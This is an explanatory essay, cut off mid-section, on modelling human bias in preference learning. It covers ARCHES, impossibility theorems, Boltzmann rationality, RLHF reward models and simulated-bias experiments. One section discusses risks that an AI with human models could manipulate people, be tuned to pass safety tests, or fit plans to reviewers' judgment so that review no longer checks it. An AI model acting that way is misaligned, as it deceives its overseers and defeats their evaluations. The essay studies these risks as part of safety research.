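# Modeling human error so that AI systems do not mistake it for preference

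## How a mistake can be read as a preference

Preference learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want from their choices, their instructions and their ratings of answers. Engineers use it when they cannot write a goal down directly, and companies use a version of it to train chatbots. But people forget, misread, run out of time and believe things that are false, so a system has to allow for these errors before it treats behavior as evidence of what someone wants. A system that ignores the errors, or allows for them in the wrong way, can mistake an error for a preference and then help the person repeat it.

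Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of two law students who fail the same final exam, one with a poor memory who reads slowly and one with an excellent memory who reads fast. Most people would guess that the first student wanted to pass but couldn't, and that the second didn't care very much. Both students failed the same exam, so these different conclusions come entirely from what the observer already believes about their abilities. An observer who mistook the slow reader for a fast one would conclude that the student didn't care about passing, even if the student had studied for months.

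A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving each outcome or action a numerical value. A *policy* fully describes what the person does in each situation. The *planner* is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into the policy. A failed exam can result from a strong wish to pass and a weak planner, or from hardly any wish to pass and a strong planner. Each of these pairs of reward function and planner is a *decomposition* of the same behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the policy alone cannot determine which decomposition is right.

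*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In the version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the data are pairs of situations and actions, such as a car's position and how an expert driver steered, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. Whether they make sense depends on how the person is assumed to plan, and the designer has to supply that assumption. The simplest choice is to assume a perfect planner, but people are at best *boundedly rational*, meaning that they decide as well as limited time, memory, attention and computation allow.

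### The usual allowance for error

The most common way to loosen the assumption of perfection is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people choose better options more often but make random errors:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × r(option))

Here r is the reward function and β, the *rationality parameter*, sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

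P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal values give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs toward 1 as A pulls ahead.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that researchers can apply the same general assumption to demonstrations, comparisons, and even a person pushing a robot away or switching it off. Language model training also uses this assumption. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common reward model as one built on the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the two-option formula above without β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that leaving β out amounts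 to setting it to 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Bradley-Terry as the most common objective.

The formula cannot represent errors that consistently push a person's choices in one direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform random noise.

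### A café and a noodle bar

Suppose a woman buys lunch at the same café on 8 working days out of 10 and eats at home on the other two. She never enters the noodle bar next door because she wrongly believes it is closed. An observer has only the café's receipts and assumes she always chooses between the café and the noodle bar, so the observer counts the two missing days as noodle days. With β = 1, the observer solves logistic(gap) = 0.8 for the gap in value and gets ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer therefore infers that the café is worth about 1.39 units more to her than the noodle bar.

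A more careful record makes the inference worse. If the observer follows her and counts zero visits to the noodle bar, a wider gap in preference between the two places always makes the data slightly more probable, so the best-fitting gap has no upper limit. Only a prior assumption about plausible values keeps the estimate finite.

If the model includes her false belief that the noodle bar is closed, she chooses between the café and home, the only options she thinks she has. Her 8 days at the café and 2 at home reasonably imply that she values the café above lunch at home by ln 4. But the chance that she walks into the noodle bar is zero whether she loves noodles or hates them, so the ten days are equally probable whatever value the noodle bar has for her. The model's estimate of her taste for noodles therefore doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans,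 Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports the same result in a simulated neighborhood of restaurants. When the model assumed that the agent did not think the noodle shop was open, the shop's value had no effect on how plausible the observed walk was. An unchanged estimate is less satisfying than a figure of 1.39, but it is correct. A sensible next step is to tell her the noodle bar is open and see where she eats.

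Collecting more of the same data would reduce random error, but not the error caused by her false belief. Suppose she knew that both places were open, preferred the café, and occasionally went in at the wrong door. Those slips would be random, and the estimate would settle as the days accumulated. For an 80/20 split, the standard error on the 1.39 is about 0.79 after 10 days and about 0.08 after 1,000. A false belief keeps her out of the noodle bar every day, so more data makes the estimate more precise without making it reflect how much she likes noodles. An error that leans in one direction, and so does not average out, is a *systematic bias*. A model of the person that leaves it out is a *misspecified model*.

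Adjusting β only partly accounts for bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming too high a β is particularly harmful, and that a β fitted to the data can approximate many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. But in a repeated choice between two options, the Boltzmann model with any positive β assigns the higher value to whichever option the person picks more often, so it ranks the two incorrectly if a bias makes the person pick the worse one most of the time.

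Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which more observations make the inference about a person's preferences worse. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day or never, so each day she waits counts as evidence that she doesn't care about it. After six days, this model assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. A second model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight whatever is immediate, which leads people to take $100 now over $110 tomorrow while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

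Accurate prediction is also not a reliable sign that the inferred values are correct. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, and a model that includes the goal but has small flaws could be less accurate. Christiano, writing about the same problem, argues that even a perfect predictor of human behavior would allow an AI system to imitate people, errors included. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the behavior to discard, and predictive accuracy does not help it decide. He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

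People who rate chatbot answers can make mistakes that look like preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. If most raters share the error, hiring more of them only reinforces it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows that when raters are mistaken about what the AI system can do, the preferences they give can lead to worse policies.

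### What ARCHES proposes

Critch and Krueger set out 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They sort the directions by how many people and AI systems are involved, and by whether the work helps people comprehend, instruct or control those systems. Four directions are relevant to mistaken preferences, and all four belong to the simplest setting, in which one person delegates to one system.

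The example of the law students and their exam comes from Direction 5, predictive models of bounded rationality. A good model of this sort would predict, from the computing resources available to a decision-maker, which decisions are too hard for it and which are easy enough. Although the example is about inferring someone's desires, the direction appears under comprehension because Critch and Krueger discuss each direction under the earliest heading it serves, and comprehension comes before instruction. They also want the models for other uses, since humans need to allow for the limits of AI systems, and AI systems for the limits of one another.

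The other three directions fall under instruction. Direction 6 is preference learning. A chief executive who asks an employee to raise profits does not want the employee to hack a competitor's bank account, and the employee has to infer this. Critch and Krueger warn that preference learning methods may need to account for the quirks of human thinking, or they will interpret errors of judgment as preferred outcomes. Direction 7 is the inference of beliefs. Their example is a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it. An intern who assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct must conclude that either the allergy has gone or the doctor means harm, but an intern who suspects the doctor doesn't know about the allergy will ask. Direction 8, human cognitive models, covers the rest of the mind. An executive sends a brief thank-you in reply to a long email from a company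 she has long wanted as a client, but she has missed the last line, which asks whether she would take the company on. Her assistant guesses that she never got to the end and asks her to look again.

Direction 8 expresses the problem as an equation, B(p) = b, where p is a person's preferences, b is their observed behavior, and B is the planner, which maps preferences to behavior. Inferring preferences means inverting B to find a p that would have produced b. Memory is part of B because it determines whether a wish to pass the exam leads to a pass. Attention is also part of B, as the unread email shows, and so is planning, because a person who fails to foresee a consequence can choose an action whose result they do not want. If any of these is modeled incorrectly, the inferred preferences will be wrong.

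Critch and Krueger expect that determining the parts of B would reduce the uncertainty about p. That seems right, provided the evidence about B is independent of b. For the law student, that evidence could come from a memory test, but not from the failed exam, which different combinations of B and p could explain. Guessing at B is also risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), which tries to learn people's biases from data, warns that a wrongly chosen model of bias can perform arbitrarily badly.

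The proposal also lacked a foundation, as its authors admitted. They wrote that in 2020 there was no satisfactory axiomatic theory of rational thinking under computational limits. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but discovering that two statements are equivalent can take an enormous amount of computation. A reasoner with finite resources will therefore break these laws, and there are no agreed rules for which violations are reasonable. The best attempt they knew of was the "logical inductor" of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, a model reasoner whose beliefs approach the laws of probability over time. This model gave no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve and no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. The law-student inference depends on such an estimate, because to excuse the first student, an observer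 has to know that a memory like hers was not enough for the exam.

### The case against detailed models of people

Critch and Krueger call human cognitive models "dual use" and see two main dangers, the first of which is manipulation. A model that shows where a person's attention fails is as useful for exploiting the failure as for correcting it. They note that social media companies already model their users to keep them engaged, and a detailed enough model might let an AI system steer a whole society toward some goal.

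The second danger is that developers could tune an AI system to pass a safety test without making it safe in situations the test doesn't cover. An independent institution could use simulated people to check how a new system treats them before its release, but developers who have the same simulated people can adjust the system until it passes. The suggested answer is for the testing institution to keep the precise models of people to itself, and for others to share human-modeling technology with more care about when and how to apply it.

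*Thoughts on Human Models*, which uses nearly the same exam analogy, extends this worry with the example of an AI system that designs a city's transit network. If the plan looks good to its reviewers, that is decent evidence that it is good when the system has no model of people, but a system with such a model may have fitted the plan to the reviewers' judgment, so their review is no longer an independent check. The essay therefore calls for more research on AI systems that do not model people at all, though it acknowledges that it is hard to see how such systems would learn what to do.

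Keeping the test models secret keeps developers from tuning their systems to them. It does much less to prevent manipulation, because an AI system need not get its model of people from a testing institution. *Thoughts on Human Models* observes that training on human text and video makes a system more likely to develop such a model by default, and developers train language models on text from the web.

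## What can be proved about inferring preferences from behavior

Suppose a man takes cake over salad every time someone offers him both. The obvious explanation is that he likes cake better and acts on it. But he could also hate cake and be so perverse that he always picks what he likes least. He could have no view on either and take cake out of habit, or he could really want the salad and lack the willpower to pass up a cake in front of him. Each explanation is a reward function together with a planner:

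| Person | Value of cake | Value of salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest value |
| Anti-rational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest value |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake, whatever the values |
| Weak-willed salad lover | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest value unless something sweet is within reach |

All four people make the same choices, but a system that plans their meals should give cake to the cake lover and salad to the cake hater and the salad lover. The creature of habit doesn't mind which.

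Armstrong and Mindermann prove that complete knowledge of a person's behavior does not rule out any account of what that person wants. They write p(R) = π when a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

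Watching him in other situations would not settle what he prefers, because the policy in the theorem already includes his behavior in those situations. Keeping no cake at home, for instance, may suggest that he loves salad and is trying to control himself, but some planner would produce the same behavior from a love of cake. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so that ambiguity does no harm. Several reward functions can also fit what a perfectly rational person does in one environment. Watching the person in enough other environments can separate them, but this is not guaranteed to help when the planner is unknown.

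### How costly a wrong guess can be

The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the value that the best policy would earn minus the value that π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy π that a system might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

There is always some reward function under which the system's policy π has at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. The value of π under −R is the negative of its value under R, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that gap or more.

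With values between −1 and 1, serving the man the wrong dish can mean a loss of 2. A system that always serves cake risks that full loss. A system that flips a coin has a worst-case average loss of 1, and no rule can do better. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out a loss this large, though real systems may lose less because the bound is for the worst case.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

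Most people would dismiss the perverse cake hater as far-fetched, and scientists often deal with far-fetched hypotheses by preferring the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would work here. They measure simplicity by *description length*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Then they construct three degenerate decompositions, which fit any policy π but tell the observer nothing useful:

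- (p_π, 0). The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner p_π returns π regardless. This is the creature of habit.
- (p_g, R_π). The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π). The person's actual choices now score −1, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

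Under the greedy pair, a person never makes a mistake. If he burns his dinner by accident, the pair implies that he wanted to burn it, and an AI system that accepted this explanation would help him do it again.

All three degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Running p on R produces the policy, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy plus a little extra code, such as a zero, a loop that finds the largest number, or a minus sign.

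A second argument applies even to the right answer. Define −p as the planner that treats R the way p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Suppose someone found the decomposition that captured the man's real wishes and weaknesses in full detail. Flipping the sign of both parts would give another decomposition of about the same length that produces the same behavior but attributes exactly the opposite wishes to him.

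These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the operations above take little code. There is no agreed definition of which languages are reasonable, and someone could design one in which the right decomposition is written as the single character "0" and every other is enormously long. "About as simple" also allows small differences in length, which can matter. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, ten extra bits for the minus signs would make the negated pair about a thousand times less likely. But that seems a poor basis for deciding what someone wants. Code that picks the lowest number is no longer than code that picks the highest, so which version is shorter may depend on the language rather than the person.

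Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude it either, because its reward function is zero, the simplest possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit a mixture that uses the habit pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

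Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the decomposition people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their case is mostly qualitative. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A decomposition that treats this as an error has to specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, as Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Some of their participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any particular decomposition therefore has to settle questions that the policy leaves open. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior,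 and they have not found one.

The argument is weakest in assuming that settling those questions adds length. It does if no short rule leads from the policy to the decomposition people would endorse. But one short rule would be to find the shortest program that produces the person's behavior and read the planner and the reward function off its parts. This might work if brains keep wanting and planning separate. Nobody can carry out that search, so the long failure to find a usable rule is weak evidence about this one. The conjecture may well be true, but the negation argument doesn't depend on it, because even if the endorsed decomposition were the shortest of all, its negative would be about as short.

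### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's proposed solution is to add *normative assumptions*, premises about what counts as an error or a reasonable goal. *Normative assumptions regret* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between two decompositions with the same policy. Both predict the same behavior, so no observation can favor either. Researchers already make such assumptions when they adopt Boltzmann rationality, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* adds others in order to learn biases from data.

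Some normative assumptions concern how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. If she wants money, she calls because her cards make it likely that she will win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she calls because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although her wishes are opposite. An observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which she wanted, but would have to know which patterns in her brain stand for the cards and which for the opponent, and her actions alone don't reveal that.

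People constantly infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong attributes this agreement to people having similar models of one another. Most people would say that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that a drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong suggests that evolution gave everyone much the same machinery for judging others, and that people judge others with the machinery they use to judge themselves. He turns this into a normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's preferences and rationality. He adds that researchers often rely on this assumption without noticing, for example when they choose a scenario in which the simulated agent looks suitably human.

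The assumption is plausible, since it requires only that human judgments about preferences be informative. But observers can agree and still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and an AI system that learned from human judgments would inherit any blind spot that most people share. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world.

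Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a related doubt about whether there is always a settled preference to recover. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences can depend on context and can be incomplete. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option without valuing them equally. If the two were exactly equal, adding $100 to one side would decide the choice, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, so it must either rank one option higher or value both equally.

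This objection doesn't refute the theorems, which hold whether or not a true R exists, but it does weaken the hope that the right normative assumption would reveal one. If the emigrant had no preference until the day of the decision, the choice shows how that person resolved the conflict on that day, and a system that inferred a stable ranking from it would be inventing that ranking. How often this happens is an empirical question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have incomplete preferences, but the problem is presumably worse for major decisions like emigration than for everyday ones like what to have for lunch.

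They are more hopeful about the planner. They suggest assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make good use of limited time and computing power, and think this may avoid the ambiguity that remains when one assumes simplicity. It would exclude the anti-rational cake hater, who puts his thinking to the worst possible use. Excluding the greedy pair, whose planner is optimal and needs little computation, would also require some limit on which reward functions are believable. Resource rationality is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though better motivated than most. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of it, in which apparent biases were good uses of computation in ancestral environments, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

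### A person who is still learning

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, but two papers from 2026 assume a particular kind of decision-maker and examine what an observer can then learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses, but not how rewarding the viewer finds them.

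One version of the model assumes a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret (the loss per choice compared with always taking the best option) shrinks toward zero. The observer can then simply guess that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If the learner's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), and values run from 0 to 1, an observer who acts on these guesses has a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 covers the first guess, which the observer makes before seeing anything.

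An observer cannot recover the full reward function from behavior. A man who always picks cake over salad has no regret if cake is worth 1 and salad 0, and also none if both are worth ½. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these possibilities, however long the observer watches. Someone who has learned well stops choosing the worse options and so stops revealing how much worse they are.

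The other version assumes a Boltzmann learner, whose estimates of the values converge on the truth but who still chooses worse options some of the time. These random mistakes make the learner less successful but make the values easier to infer. The observer estimates the values by counting how often each option is chosen, taking logarithms and dividing by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate when the overall level of the values is fixed by convention. The average error shrinks toward zero if the learner improves quickly enough and every option keeps a reasonable share of the choices.

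The method requires the right β. If β is 2 instead of 1, an 80/20 split like the one at the café implies half as large a gap in value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, guarantees for two other goals with a Boltzmann learner: matching the person's choice probabilities and identifying the best option. They also concede that the model doesn't capture bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to estimate the values perfectly.

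### A biased user who acts like an unbiased one

Both of those models assume that the person eventually gets things right. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider users whose perception stays distorted. A user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, finds the best option quickly when perception is accurate.

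The user with a fixed bias sees a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ therefore appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Take u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, with one option that really succeeds 20% of the time and another that succeeds 60% of the time. The apparent rates are

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

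0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The user comes to favor the option that fails four times out of five, and an observer who sees only the choices will conclude that it is better. Biechy and colleagues prove that an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs, in a world where the true rates are 0.68 and 0.44, would act the same way. Given the same record of perceived outcomes, both users hold the same beliefs and choose with the same probabilities, and the next outcome looks like a success to both with probability ν. Their behavior therefore has the same distribution after any number of rounds, and no method that uses only actions can do better than a coin flip at telling them apart. In simulations, trained classifiers scored about 50%, including in a case close to this one (u = 0.3, v = 0.8). Qwen3-4B, a small language model, also scored about 50%.

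The example is extreme. The formula can be rewritten as ν = v + (u − v)μ, so the order of the options reverses only when u is smaller than v, meaning the user is more likely to see a failure as a success than to see a success as one. With a milder bias, such as u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the order stays the same and every gap shrinks to 60% of its true size. The observer would still correctly identify the favorite but underestimate how much better it is. The result also holds only if the observer does not see the outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who saw the real payoffs could tell the two users apart.

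Intervention can also help with a different bias, confirmation bias. In the paper's model, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such users can get stuck on a bad option permanently, and by round 1,000 of one simulation they had lost 17 times as much value as unbiased users. To expose the bias, the observer makes a trusted option fail repeatedly, which leads an unbiased user to give up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. The test took 16 rounds to identify the bias with 95% accuracy when the observer also dictated which option the user took. It took 27 rounds when the observer waited for the user to choose the option freely, but unbiased users then experienced about 10 imposed failures instead of 16. These figures are for a strong bias and a user who already trusts the option. With a much weaker bias, the free-choice version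 had not reached 95% accuracy after 600 rounds.

A model can pick up signs that a user is biased and still misjudge whether the user is biased. When Qwen3-4B read the records of these interventions, its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right at most 68% of the time.

The same test can fail for a fixed bias. If v = 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so forced failures look the same to the biased user and to the unbiased user in the other world. If v is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently. The user in the worked example would see four out of five forced failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues have no result on how many rounds the test would take, and they leave open which interventions work best. They also don't know whether watching without intervening could identify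 confirmation bias, since their impossibility proof covers only fixed biases.

Biechy and colleagues do not propose the test for real users. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and a user who persists may be right about the option. Identifying a bias also doesn't correct it. They write that observers should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that the user can verify.

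## Experiments with simulated mistakes

In a simulation, researchers choose the reward function and program the mistakes, so they can score an inferred reward function against the true one. They can't do this with real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that experimenters cannot assign a bias to someone, because people have a mix of biases, some of which nobody has discovered yet. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, since their answers may be biased too, and an experimenter with the wrong theory of those biases would never find out that it was wrong. The drawback of simulation is that a simulated person makes only the mistakes someone thought to program, so a method that works on a simulated procrastinator may fail on a real one.

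### Learning a bias from data

Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that a system looking for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. They therefore tried to learn the bias from data instead of choosing one in advance.

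Behavior alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function, so the experiments relied on added assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks. A perverse planner can also be consistent, so the experiments added a second assumption, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward function for some of the tasks.

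The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its structure imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each location from the values of its neighbors. To reproduce the observed behavior, researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

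Algorithm 1 trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then infers the rewards for 1,000 other tasks. Algorithm 2 assumes that the demonstrator is near-optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and makes an initial guess at the rewards. Then it adjusts both the planner and the rewards to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator. Starting with a near-optimal planner is meant to keep the algorithm from learning a perverse one.

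The tasks were random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward and gives in to a smaller one on the way.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.
- A myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead.
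- An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping.
- An underconfident demonstrator overestimates it.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a version with Boltzmann noise, for twelve in total. To score a method, Shah and colleagues had an optimal planner pursue the rewards that the method inferred, then measured how much true reward the planner collected as a percentage of the maximum. For a fair comparison, the methods that assumed optimality or Boltzmann rationality used the same kind of network, trained on simulated agents of the assumed type. The table averages the published scores for each group of demonstrators.

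| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (near-optimal start) | 84–87% | 86% | 85–86% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption. But on the demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality did as well as Algorithm 1, even though five of the six were biased. One reason is that the score mostly depends on finding the most valuable square, as Rohin Shah told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview. A biased demonstrator who reaches that square by a silly route still reveals where it is. The best evidence that Algorithm 1 learned something about bias comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored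 about 99% on both, while assuming Boltzmann rationality scored 77% and 75%.

When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point from Algorithm 2, its average score fell to between −4% and 3%, as the impossibility result predicts. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed. For the optimal demonstrator, one version of Algorithm 2 predicted more moves without the near-optimal start (72.4%) than with it (63.6%), even though the rewards it inferred without that start were worthless.

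### Was the benefit really "dwarfed"?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm and tested it on the optimal demonstrator. The exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1.

That comparison favors the exact planner because it modeled that demonstrator correctly. On the same demonstrator with noise, it scored 8.7%. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, below both learning algorithms and the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So the conclusion seems right for demonstrators without noise and wrong for noisy ones, and real people are presumably noisy. The natural comparison would be with an exact planner that handles noise, but the published results don't include one.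 Shah told Filan that assuming Boltzmann rationality would have worked better without the approximate network. That is plausible, but we can't tell from these results whether it would have scored above 89.5%.

Shah was also surprised by how little the known rewards helped, since they give the planner correct information to learn from. He called the assumption that some rewards are known "unrealistic in practice". Filan suggested approximating it with an idea from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. For anyone who maximizes expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows part of the reward function. But people who misjudge probabilities may also misjudge what the tickets are worth. By the time of the interview, Shah thought AI systems would need to account for human biases at some point but doubted that this particular method would matter.

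### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer could learn with a perfect model of the person's bias. Critch had co-written ARCHES the year before, and this is close to a test of its proposal under ideal conditions. They began with the equation that an ideal planner solves to find the value V of each situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

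The sum runs over the situations s′ that might follow. P is the probability of each one, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the *discount rate*, which sets how much the future counts. Changing each part of the equation produces a different kind of irrationality. For example, lowering γ makes the person myopic, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average adds noise.

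Chan and colleagues simulated irrational people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. An observer that knew each person's bias exactly used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from their behavior. Given enough data, every kind of irrationality except one based on loss aversion was more informative at some strength than rational behavior, which the researchers had expected to be the most informative. Extreme versions often made inference worse.

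In a driving simulation, a driver who planned only a few steps ahead revealed more about their preferences than one who planned further. The driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and an observer wants to know how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed. A myopic driver, who plans only three steps ahead, also merges if speed matters little to them, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The observer starts with four equally likely answers, so its uncertainty is ln 4, or about 1.39. Watching the driver who plans further ahead reduced that uncertainty by 0.004, and watching the myopic driver reduced it by about 0.70, or half.

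They also proved a general version with a choice between two options. Suppose A is worth some positive whole number and B is worth 0. A rational person always picks A, so an observer can't tell from the choices how much A is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3, so the observer can work out the value from the frequencies. The proof assumes that the observer knows these frequencies exactly. Distinguishing a value of 5 from 6 requires distinguishing 99.3% from 99.8%, which takes on the order of a thousand choices.

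The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated irrational people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. In one gridworld, a myopic person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

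In many cases, though, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did a model that confused two forms of myopia. This is encouraging for ARCHES, but it is easier to get the type right when people have only one bias each, as they did here. Chan and colleagues also concede that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model.

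### Whether small errors stay small

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the model's probability for each action matches the person's and grows as the probabilities differ more.

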